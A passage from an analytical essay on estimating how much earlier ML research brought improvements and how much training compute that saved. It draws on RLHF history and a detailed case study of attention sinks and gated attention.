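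By this method, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. That figure is the size of the jump relative to a trend. It doesn't mean that people would have waited until 3943 for a telegraph without the cable. The measure therefore resembles progress-equivalent months much more than T. The main difference is that it subtracts the time since the previous improvement, so a fix worth 2.1 months that came a month after the previous improvement is a jump of only 1.1 months.

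The AI Impacts results also show that the size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on the trend chosen. The Great Eastern, a giant steamship, was a jump of about 400 years in ship size against an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years against a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. In AI, neither AlexNet's image recognition nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced a jump of more than ten years, the study's threshold. At 2.83-fold growth a year, a fix worth ten years of progress would need a multiplier of about 33,000, which is more than Ho and colleagues estimate for all algorithmic progress in language models from 2012 to 2023.

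### Estimating the counterfactual date

To estimate T, one needs some model of how others would have found the fix. A simple one has k groups that search independently, each with a constant rate r of finding the fix per year. The chance that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−k·r·t), and the expected delay is

1/(k · r)

Three groups, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, have a combined rate of 1.5 a year, so the expected delay is two-thirds of a year, or eight months. Half of the possible delays are shorter than 5.5 months, one in ten is shorter than a month, and one in ten is longer than 18 months.

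The groups should include the analyst's own colleagues, who would probably have tried something else if she had not done her study. Groups need not be equally good, because their rates can be added. But the model assumes that they succeed or fail independently, and groups that read the same papers may all overlook the same thing. The model also assumes a constant rate, so a group's chance of finding the fix soon does not rise as it searches. That assumption suits a search for an idea better than a sweep through a fixed list of settings, where each failure leaves fewer settings to try.

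Uncertainty about r makes the expected delay longer. If r, the rate for each of the three groups, is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, it still averages 0.5, but the expected delay is the average of 40 months and 4.4 months, or about 22 months. The delay is proportional to 1/r, so the slow case raises the average more than the fast case lowers it.

Past failures give some evidence about the rate at which a group finds the fix. Suppose three groups had looked for four years without finding it. If each group's rate were above 0.25 per year, the chance of twelve group-years without success would be below 5 percent. The rate is therefore probably no higher than that, which puts the expected delay with three groups at 16 months or more. Only years after the fix became worth finding should be included. The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues studied began to ruin 8-bit inference at about 6.7 billion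 parameters, so years in which a group had only smaller models should be left out.

### What simultaneous discoveries reveal

Once a fix is public, rivals stop looking for it, and nobody learns when they would have found it. Independent discoveries, which sociologists call multiples, are an exception, because the second discoverer was already working toward the same result. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes that the history of science contains thousands of multiples, and mentions a list of about 150 that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a bolder claim Merton made in 1961, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples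 and that those made only once need a special explanation.

If Merton is right, T is rarely infinite, but it can still be long. He points out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many people it takes to make success likely within a given period. With fewer people at work, the discovery may not come in that period. In the model above, cutting the groups from three to one raises the expected delay from eight months to two years.

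Merton also argues that a scientific genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who would together have made the same discoveries later. So the expected delay depends on which groups are looking. If one group has a rate of 1.3 per year and two others have 0.1 each, the total is again 1.5, and the expected delay is eight months. If the strong group is busy with something else, the expected delay is five years.

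T can be observed more directly when the first discovery stays secret. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. The interval between discovery and rediscovery shows how long others took without his work. The same interval exists when a company keeps a fix to itself, but outsiders can measure it only if the company later reveals when it found the fix.

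*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) has more systematic data, from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Nearly all journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a team had already uploaded its structure when a rival's version of the same or a very similar protein became public. These races involved about 5 percent of all projects.

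In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University uploaded nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013. Irvine's became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about two months later.

The other 95 percent of projects may also have had competition, because a rival who was a year behind doesn't appear in these races. Suppose 5 percent of discoveries have a rival who would finish within four months, and rivals finish at the same constant rate for every discovery. That rate is then about 0.15 a year, and the expected delay until a rival finishes is 6.5 years. But some proteins attract many teams and others attract one, so an average like this describes few of them well.

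The date a beaten team eventually finishes can also be a misleading counterfactual, because it tends to overstate T. Hill and Stein found that teams took 1.4 years longer to get from collecting data to uploading a structure if a rival published between those two stages rather than later. Many of the teams beaten between the stages used that time to add structures and more analysis of what the protein does. Slow teams are also more likely to be beaten in that interval.

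Researchers may overestimate how close their rivals were. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would publish first between submission and publication. The rate in the data was 3 percent. If engineers make the same mistake, they will say too often that someone else was about to find a fix.

Hill and Stein also describe two other ways to find near-simultaneous work. Bikard looks for "twin" papers that later papers often cite together, and Thompson and Kuhn look for patent applications that examiners rejected for lack of novelty. Bikard's method misses both pairs in which one paper took nearly all the citations and projects that the losing team abandoned.

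This evidence applies only loosely to neural networks. A protein has one correct structure, but a fault in a model often has several remedies, and somebody may find a different one first. When valuing a fix, the delay should be counted until something about as good is available, even if nobody has rediscovered the fix itself. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive. Of those surveyed, 80 percent rarely or never share a paper before journal publication, while machine-learning researchers routinely do. Researchers who read their rivals' drafts may finish or abandon a problem sooner.

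### From invention to use

A fix saves no training compute until engineers use it, so T depends on adoption as well as invention. Merton argues that repeat discoveries can be useful, because a published finding can go unnoticed until somebody discovers it again, and each further discovery makes others more likely to notice it.

How much time the analysis saved on registers for vision models depends on when those models would have had registers without it, which could have been much later than 2023. The mechanism already existed for text, so the analysis could have advanced only its use in vision models, not its invention.

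If engineers take equally long to adopt a fix with or without the analysis, the adoption lag cancels out of T. But an explanation may shorten the lag by making engineers more willing to risk a change in an expensive run. Suppose tuning would have found a fix two months later, and engineers would then have tested it for six months before adopting it. If the explanation lets them adopt it after three months of testing, T is 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 months, three of which come from faster adoption.

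Large training runs start only occasionally, so T varies widely. If a company starts one every six months, a fix that is ready one month earlier makes no difference five times out of six. In the remaining case, it gets into a run it would have missed and T is six months, so the average is still one month.

T can also differ between users. A company that had already found the fix privately has a T of zero, while everyone else may gain years. If the next company to find the fix would not have published it, the public would have got it later than that company. The total saving is the sum of the savings for each user.

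### An estimate for training with human feedback

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a rare attempt to put a number on how much a piece of research sped up AI. Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF did not come from studying a model's internals, but we can still ask how much later it would have arrived without that research.

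Christiano estimates that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, though he calls this a wild guess. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about 4.4 days.

He argues that others would have developed RLHF anyway by the time it mattered commercially. One commenter applied a version of the necessity test, saying that if this was true, the work must have had no net effect. The reply was that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering.

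Christiano also gives a reason to be skeptical of claims of large effects. People who work on safety are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed up progress, and each additional person working at the same time adds less. Their accidental contribution should therefore be a small part of total progress unless the details of a case show otherwise. For example, if 1 percent of researchers contributed an average share of progress for a year, they would bring the field forward by about 3.7 days.

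One commenter thought RLHF had mattered much more, because it made a success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By then, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and the commenter excluded it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. In the rediscovery model, this is evidence of a low rate. However, OpenAI had published its first RLHF results in 2017, so the other labs didn't have to rediscover the method to use it. Christiano thought they would have adopted it once their models were good enough to make it worthwhile.

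They also disagreed about the next-best alternative. Christiano thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney. Microsoft appeared to have trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the commenter called it economically unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since some older models without RLHF didn't share its faults. Sydney alone can't settle this, because it differed from ChatGPT in other ways, including its access to web search.

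Christiano guessed that human-level AI would come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release, while the commenter estimated closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both knew the history well, so the gap between them is a fair indication of how uncertain such estimates are. Christiano suggested that it would be more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long, than to credit it with billions of dollars of new investment.

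### Compute saved by an early fix

The same idea works for compute. A fix with a constant multiplier m, which comes into use T earlier than it otherwise would have, saves

(1 − 1/m) × (training compute spent during T)

The second factor is what its users would have spent on training without the fix. If they spend C₀ a year when the fix arrives and their spending grows at a rate g_c, the saving is

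(1 − 1/m) · C₀ · (e^(g_c·T) − 1)/g_c

If compute use starts at a rate C₀ of 10²⁶ FLOP a year and grows fourfold annually, g_c is ln 4, or 1.39, and six months' use totals 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A fix with a multiplier m of 1.2 saves a sixth of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the users put the gain into better models instead, m − 1 replaces 1 − 1/m and the figure is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any search compute that the analysis saved is additional.

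| Multiplier | Time advanced | Compute saved (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.2 | 2 years | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1 month | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.02 | 2 years | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

If a fix arrives no earlier than it would have anyway (T = 0), it saves nothing, however large its multiplier. A fix that doubles efficiency but arrives only a month early saves about a fifth as much as one that adds 2 percent and arrives two years early. Under the necessity test, a fix is necessary only if T is infinite, meaning it would never have arrived otherwise, so every row of the table comes out as "not necessary."

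If another remedy appears during T, the fix is worth less from then on, so the total saving is the sum of each period's saving, calculated with that period's multiplier.

### When the average saving is infinite

The formula needs a value of T, and the rediscovery model gives a range of possible values. It seems natural to average the saving over all of them, but the result can be absurd. Let R be the total rate at which others would find the fix, equal to k · r for equal groups. The chance that nobody has found it by time t is e^(−R·t), while spending has grown to C₀ · e^(g_c·t). Adding up the product of the two over all future times gives an expected saving of

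(1 − 1/m) · C₀/(R − g_c)

This holds only if R is greater than g_c. Otherwise compute grows at least as fast as the chance of a long delay shrinks, and the expected saving is infinite. The table uses the same multiplier and spending as before and gives savings in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Total rate R (per year) | Median T | Median saving | Expected saving | Expected saving, first two years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
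| 3.0 | 2.8 months | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 months | 1.1 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 5.9 months | 1.2 | 122 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 | 6.4 months | 1.3 | Infinite | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 months | 7.0 | Infinite | 9.2 |

The three groups, each with a rate of 0.5, have a combined R of 1.5, barely above 1.39. If each group's rate were 0.46, R would be 1.38 and the expected saving would be infinite. The median saving would hardly change, and no one could distinguish the two rates using the evidence discussed here.

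When averaging over several plausible rates, the overall average is infinite if there is even a 1 percent chance that R is below 1.39, or a small chance that nobody else would ever have found the fix.

The infinite averages come from assuming that spending quadruples every year forever. After ten years, spending would be about a million times as high, and the average depends on rare cases in which the fix stays undiscovered until then. Real budgets will eventually stop growing that fast, and most components will be obsolete by then. If new designs make the fix useless at a rate of 0.5 a year, that rate adds to R. With three groups, the expected saving then falls from 15 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

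Reporting the median saving, or the average over a stated, fixed window such as two years, is safer. The median does not reflect how long the longest delays are, so a reader also needs the probability that T exceeds the window, which is 5 percent with three groups and a two-year window. The window should match the period over which someone could reasonably forecast both compute spending and the component's use.

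### Whether a temporary lead compounds

All of these savings stop on the counterfactual date. They could understate the fix's value if the compute saved during T also speeds up research whose results last. An early fix has little lasting effect if progress mainly follows the growth of budgets, chips and staff, which arrive on the same dates either way, but some of the lead could persist if each advance depends on how good the existing algorithms are.

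A generous estimate of the lasting benefit assumes that a fix with a multiplier of 1.2 arrives six months early and reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as large runs. Researchers can then run 1.2 times as many experiments with the same compute. If progress were proportional to the number of experiments, they would do 7.2 months' worth of research in six months, and would still be 1.2 months ahead when the fix would otherwise have arrived. At 2.83-fold growth a year, that lead equals a lasting multiplier of 1.11, more than half the size of the fix on a log scale. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of experiments, the remaining lead would be 0.6 months and the multiplier 1.05.

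If the pace of research depended only on the state of the algorithms, the remaining lead would stay at 1.2 months, because developers would follow the same path as they would have without the early fix, just that much sooner. If the pace also depends on budgets and chips, the lead should shrink.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) offers indirect evidence from interviews with five AI researchers. They guessed that a company with 900 times its present research labour, all done by AI, might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. Most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main limit, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. This suggests that a fix that reduces the compute experiments need could speed up later research. But the researchers also said that small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so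 saving compute would mostly help with larger ones.

A fix might also speed up research by making AI assistants better. If 900 times the labour makes research 2 to 20 times faster, and the relationship is a power law, the exponent is between 0.10 and 0.44. Even if a fix increased effective labour by 20 percent for six months, research would be 0.1 to 0.5 months ahead at the end. The evidence for the exponent is weak, because it consists of five guesses from interviews in March 2024, which is a long time ago for this question.

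AI Impacts found some jumps that came just before faster growth. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin per year until a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin per year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour per year until a British jet's flight in 1956, and by 129 afterwards. But the new technology may explain the faster growth regardless of when it arrived. If the same superconductor had appeared in 1990, the faster growth might have started then. AI Impacts also chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these examples don't show how often a modest improvement speeds up later progress.

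Christiano's post gives a reason to expect the opposite. He argues that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress for a while, but people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly, cancelling most of the delay. By the same reasoning, later progress would partly cancel an early gain. For a small fix that came a few months early, it seems best to leave compounding out of the main estimate and give the 1.2 months, or its equivalent, as a separate upper figure.

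## A full valuation: attention sinks and gated attention

Gated attention is a small addition to the attention step that lets a head switch off its own output. It suits a full valuation because researchers proposed it after diagnosing a fault in June 2023, and a different team published the losses of dozens of models with and without gates in May 2025. The second team did not give a compute multiplier or estimate how much later the gate would have come without the diagnosis, so the values below are calculated from published results, with guesses where there are no data.

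### Heads that have nothing to add

An attention head that links pronouns to names, for example, has nothing useful to add at most positions, but it can't skip them because its softmax weights must sum to one. Transformers learn to put almost all of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero instead. Suppose a head can see 100 tokens and gives the first a score of 8 and the others a score of 0. The first token then gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 99), or about 97 percent, of the weight. If its value vector is near zero, the head changes almost nothing.

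In language models the attention sink is usually the first token, since every later token can attend to it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 210 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*. They note that in Llama and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads, and they describe the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for the sink.

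*Quantizable Transformers*, published by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of Qualcomm in June 2023, diagnoses why transformers produce the outliers that make 8-bit rounding so difficult. In two late layers of BERT, an older language model, more than 97 percent of the outliers were at separators, full stops and commas. One head gave these tokens almost all of its attention weight, and their values were small, so the head left most vectors nearly unchanged. In an image model, uninformative background patches played the same role.

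Bondarenko and colleagues then explained why this produces outliers. Softmax can't give a token a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the sink's score further above the others. Normalization shrinks large numbers before the attention step, so the previous layer has to output enormous ones to keep the gap wide. These outliers tend to grow as training continues.

One of their remedies was a gate on each head's output:

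gated output = σ(G(x)) · attention output

Here G is a small learned function of the token's vector x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.02, the head contributes 2 percent of what it otherwise would, whatever its attention weights are. The head can therefore contribute almost nothing without using an attention sink. The simplest version of the gate increased BERT's size by less than 0.009 percent.

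Bondarenko and colleagues credit part of the diagnosis to two groups that argued in 2019 that BERT's heads attend to separators when they have no operation to perform. Bondarenko's group added the link to outliers and a change to the architecture.

### From the diagnosis to working models

A simpler remedy had been available in software for years. PyTorch's 2021 *MultiheadAttention* documentation, for version 1.8.1, describes an option, add_zero_attn, that adds an all-zero key and value. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.multihead_attention* has the same option, switched off by default. The zero key scores 0 against every query, and the zero value adds nothing to the output. If ten real tokens each have a score of −5, they share about 6 percent of the attention weight and the zero token gets the rest.

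On 24 July 2023, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, argued that the standard attention formula contains a mistake. His fix adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

weight of token i = e^(x_i) / (1 + Σ e^(x_j))

In September 2023, Xiao, Tian and colleagues pointed out in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that Miller's fix is equivalent to adding a token with an all-zero key and value, so it does the same calculation as the old software option.

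Xiao, who had also led the work on SmoothQuant, and colleagues named attention sinks. They were trying to run language models on endless text by storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. The perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model rose to 5,158 when they kept only the last 1,024 tokens, but was 5.40 when they kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the position of these tokens mattered far more than their meaning. This analysis led directly to its own deployment fix, which was up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent tokens at every step.

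They also tested Miller's version, which adds a zero token, in models with 160 million parameters. With the first four tokens kept, perplexity was 18.05 for the standard model and 18.01 for the zero-token model, which still relied on other early tokens as sinks. This older option is therefore a poor substitute for a gate, at least in a model this small, and hardly reduces a gate's potential value.

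In the same month, Darcet and colleagues published a paper on registers for vision models. Four pieces of work on closely related behaviour had now appeared in about four months, though they weren't all independent, since Xiao and colleagues cite both Miller and Bondarenko. Without the Qualcomm study, somebody else would probably have described do-nothing heads within a few months, but it is less clear that they would have proposed a gate.

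The large test came in May 2025, when Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. (They are a different group from the Qiu and colleagues who studied optimizers.) OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, gave each head a learned term in the softmax denominator, which is closer to Miller's proposal than to a gate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September, used the gate. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that Kimi K3 also uses the gate, in the 24 of its 93 layers that attend to the whole text.

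### What the large comparison found

Qiu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on a mixture-of-experts model that has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.54 billion of them for each token. They trained every variant on 400 billion tokens. They tested gates on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the combined output of all heads. They also tested three ways of adding parameters without a gate. The best of these used more query heads and added as many parameters as the most detailed gate.

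| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| More query heads | 5.953 | Not reported |
| Gate for every number in each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Gate values shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate that can't close below one half | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| No gate, but normalized head outputs | 5.847 | Not reported |

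The version with one gate per head is closest to the 2023 proposal. It adds only 1.6 million parameters and gives nearly all of the improvement.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. First, a head applies one linear transformation to make the values and another to its output, and two linear steps in a row can do no more than one. A gate between them removes this restriction. Second, they found that the gates were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116, which lets a head discard information irrelevant to the current token. This explanation is close to the 2023 diagnosis.

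The results suggest that removing the sink accounts for only part of the gain. The gate that can't close below one half left the sink almost untouched but still achieved 47 percent of the best gate's reduction in loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Sharing gate values across heads left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token and achieved 85 percent of the reduction. Someone who knew only that heads need a way to do nothing would have tried the right change but probably expected a smaller gain.

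The gate also made training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained a deeper model, with 48 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens at a high learning rate. The ordinary version diverged, while the gated version finished with a perplexity of 7.078. The gated version reached 7.101 at a lower learning rate, so the higher rate helped only slightly. In a shorter run of 400 billion tokens, the higher rate made the gated model's perplexity slightly worse but improved most of its benchmark scores.

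Engineers had another remedy for the instability. Sandwich normalization, from 2021, rescales the output of each step before the model adds it to the token's vector. With it, the ordinary 48-layer model could train at the high learning rate in the shorter run, and reached a perplexity of 7.407, against 7.421 for the ordinary model at the lower rate. Sandwich normalization therefore gave nearly the same protection as the gate, but almost none of the improvement in loss.

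Some of the benefit appears only on long inputs. Qiu and colleagues trained two models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended their limit to 128,000 without further training. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, before the extension. At 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.8 and 31.7. There is no good way to convert this larger gap into compute, because a developer who wanted to close it would be more likely to train on longer texts than to train the same model for longer.

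### A compute multiplier from three kinds of run

To turn the drop in loss into a compute multiplier m, one needs to know how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The mixture-of-experts models can't supply this, because they all trained on the same amount of text. But Qiu and colleagues trained a 28-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on both 400 billion and 3.5 trillion tokens. Without a gate, its perplexity fell from 7.499 to 6.180, so the loss fell by 0.193. The amount of text grew by a factor of 8.75, whose natural logarithm is 2.17. The slope is therefore

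s = 0.193/2.17 = 0.089

per e-fold of tokens, meaning every time the amount of text grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to tokens, so a gate that lowers the loss by Δ is worth

m = e^(Δ/s)

This replaces the usual formula for m and doesn't require an estimate of the irreducible loss.

| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Perplexity without the gate | Perplexity with the gate | Drop in loss | Estimated m |
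|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, 400 billion tokens | 7.499 | 7.404 | 0.0127 | 1.15 |
| 28 layers, 3.5 trillion tokens | 6.180 | 6.130 | 0.0081 | 1.10 |
| 48 layers, 1 trillion tokens | 7.363 | 7.101 | 0.0362 | 1.50 |

Each row compares two models with the same number of parameters and about the same compute, because the researchers shrank the feed-forward step to make room for the gate. They report that the gate slows training by less than 2 percent, so the 1.10 would be about 1.08 if measured in time.

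The slope is the weakest part of the estimate. The longer runs used twice the batch size and a somewhat higher learning rate, so some of the fall in perplexity from 7.499 to 6.180 may not be due to the extra text. The perplexities are also averages over test sets as different as Chinese, law and computer code, and the logarithm of an average perplexity isn't quite the average loss.

A straight line also ignores the flattening of the curve. Whitfill cites an exponent of −0.37 from experiments with a fixed algorithm. If the reducible loss falls as tokens to that power, the curve is steeper than average at 400 billion tokens and shallower at 3.5 trillion. The two estimates then become 1.11 and 1.15 instead of 1.15 and 1.10, so the apparent decline with longer training may come from the method rather than the gate.

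Another correction works in the opposite direction. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens gets 235 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the roughly 20 that make the best use of compute. Without the gate, a developer could have achieved the same improvement with less compute by enlarging the model instead of training it on more text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, extra compute lowers such a model's loss about 1.5 times as fast when spent on size as when spent on text. At 3.5 trillion tokens the ratio is about 2.8. This would cut the original estimates to 1.10 and 1.03. But developers often keep a model small because it is cheaper to run, and the uncorrected figures are more relevant to them.

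The estimate of 1.50 for the 48-layer model uses a slope borrowed from a different model, and its baseline looks weak. At the borrowed slope, going from 400 billion to a trillion tokens should have lowered the ordinary model's perplexity from 7.421 to about 6.84, but it fell only to 7.363. The longer run used four times the batch size, so it had only about 60,000 training steps instead of 95,000, which may explain the poor result. The 48-layer model's own slope would give an implausible multiplier of about 70. Most of the 1.50 may reflect the gate's tolerance of unsuitable settings. The estimate for the same model in the 400-billion-token run is 1.22.

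The mixture-of-experts results are a reason not to dismiss large values. With the borrowed slope, the best gate would have a multiplier of 1.66 over the ordinary model and 1.44 over the one with more query heads. But if these models' loss falls twice as fast with extra text as that slope implies, the 1.66 becomes 1.29. A multiplier as large as 1.5 would need a second measurement, because that single fix would equal 42 percent, on a log scale, of all the scale-invariant gains that Gundlach and colleagues counted up to 2023.

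Small differences in tuning also affect the multiplier. If better settings lowered the loss of the ungated model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens by 0.003, the cutoff in Wen and colleagues' tuning, and left the gated model's loss unchanged, the multiplier would drop from 1.10 to 1.06. Qiu and colleagues say they optimized the baseline's settings in most experiments, but they don't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

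Comparing the gate with the next-best alternative reduces the gate's estimated value more. Other researchers had normalized the output of attention heads before 2025, and this change achieved 67 percent of the best gate's reduction in loss with almost no new parameters. If engineers would otherwise have used normalization, and if the same proportion holds for the dense models, a multiplier of 1.10 for the gate falls to 1.03 when measured against normalization. There is little sign that engineers were about to use normalization, although it was available.

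### The price of the search

Each mixture-of-experts variant took about

6 × 2.54 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is nearly three times as much as the whole automated search that produced Primer. The paper lists 24 such variants, for a total of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The runs with dense models took roughly as much again.

A team that trusted the 2023 diagnosis could have trained only four of the 24 variants: an ordinary model, one with a gate per head, one with a more detailed gate, and one with extra parameters for comparison. Leaving out the other 20 would have saved about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate is generous, because at least five of the 24 variants served to explain the gate after it was found.

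The diagnosis took hardly any compute. The largest model that Bondarenko and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters. Training it on about 13 billion tokens took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute used to train one variant in the later search.

However, Qiu and colleagues ran the whole search. They tested gates on the queries and keys, although a theory about heads that do nothing gives no reason to try them, and these gates hardly helped. There is no evidence that the diagnosis let them skip any runs, so it probably saved no search compute in practice.

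### How much earlier the gate came

If the diagnosis did not contribute to the search, the time advanced T is zero. The reasons Qiu and colleagues give for their study support that premise. Several recent designs contained gates, and it was unclear how much of their benefit came from the gates rather than from other changes. One of these designs, Switch Heads, selects among several sets of parameters in an attention head for each token. When the team reduced these to a single set, so that only a gate remained, perplexity still fell from 6.026 to 5.808. This result is a reason to study gates even without knowing about attention sinks.

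Other groups were also close to this fix. Gates had been common in neural networks since the LSTM. In March 2025, two months before the Qwen team's paper, a model called the Forgetting Transformer already had one on the output of softmax attention. Its developers reported significant improvements.

However, Qiu and colleagues call the 2023 paper the work most closely related to theirs. By 2025, attention sinks were a well-known fault that researchers wanted to fix, which may have influenced which gates the team tried or how seriously it took the one that performed best. Their paper discusses sinks after the results, but that order is weak evidence of which idea came first. The explanation could also have led other developers to adopt the gate sooner.

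If there was a one in four chance that the team would not have singled out this gate without the earlier work on sinks, and somebody else would then have needed eight more months, the average of T is two months and its median is zero. Both inputs are guesses, and a reader who finds the influence of the 2023 work implausible would set T to zero.

The upper bound assumes that engineers adopted the gate as soon as Bondarenko and colleagues proposed it, 23 months before the Qwen team's paper. They didn't, and the evidence available in June 2023 gave them little reason to. In versions of OPT, an open language model, the gate lowered perplexity from 15.84 to 15.55 at 125 million parameters and from 13.19 to 13.01 at 350 million, but raised it from 12.13 to 12.21 at 1.3 billion. Bondarenko and colleagues warned that their improvements were small and might not hold in larger models.

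The gate was designed for 8-bit rounding, but even there the result at the largest size was mixed. Rounding raised the ordinary model's perplexity to 990 and the gated model's to only 30, but the rounded gated model was still much worse than the original. Engineers at the time could use SmoothQuant instead, which needed no retraining.

Two runs like those Qiu and colleagues did later, one with the gate and one without, could have settled the matter much sooner using about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A company using 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year for training in mid-2023 would have recovered that compute in about a week with a multiplier of 1.10. The diagnosis made a valuable change possible, but for nearly two years nobody published a test large enough to show the benefit.

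### What the 2026 studies change

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2023 diagnosis covers only some sinks. In vision transformers, the paper reports some heads that do nothing by attending to a token with a near-zero value, as Bondarenko and colleagues had described. It also reports heads whose sink has a value of ordinary size. These heads broadcast nearly the same information to every position instead of doing nothing.

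To check this, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks' values in trained models. Setting the values to zero had little effect for sinks in heads that do nothing, but removing the contribution of broadcasting sinks changed the model's internal vectors. Adding gates to a model eliminated the do-nothing sinks and increased the broadcasting ones. Registers absorbed most of the attention, but both behaviours continued inside them. Combining gates with a separate pathway for information shared across the whole image gave the best results.

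This changes what to expect from gates elsewhere, but not the losses in the table above. The Qwen team's figure of 4.8 percent measures attention on the first token, so it doesn't show whether broadcasting moved to other tokens. So far the evidence for an increase in broadcasting comes only from vision models. If a later remedy handles both kinds of sink better, the gate will be worth less from then on.

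Sinks can also arise in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to three interacting parts: a constant that the model adds to every query, the first layer's processing of the position signal, and the way later layers turn that signal into keys. In the layers studied, later tokens put 56 percent of their attention on the first position. Removing the constant cut this to 25 percent, and replacing the first position's signal with the second's cut it to 2 percent. Yet for each of these parts, there are models that lack it and still have sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that many changes to the architecture may not carry over from one kind of model to another. A gate should carry over better than most, because it acts on the head's output however the sink arose.

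A small experiment by Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the gate's main effect. They trained models with about a million parameters, using three random seeds for each design. Attention on the first token averaged 31.6 percent without the gate and 26.1 percent with it, but the three ungated models ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent, so the researchers called the comparison inconclusive. They attributed the weak effect to the gates still being mostly open after 1,500 training steps, with an average value of 0.69 instead of 0.116, which meant the heads had not learned to switch themselves off.

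This is weak evidence about large models, as Rizwan and colleagues also note. Another of their results supports the original diagnosis. When they trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token, attention on the first token fell to 4.9 percent. Heads then had far fewer positions where they had to produce an output even though none was needed.

The more worrying result comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues, whose much larger models showed no clear benefit from combining an output gate with normalized queries and keys. In the Qwen team's 28-layer models, the gate raised the average of six benchmarks by 0.9 points after 400 billion tokens and by 1.2 points after 3.5 trillion. The two sets of results are compatible if the true gain is small. Companies went on to use the gate in expensive models, which suggests that the gain isn't zero.

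### Low, central and high values

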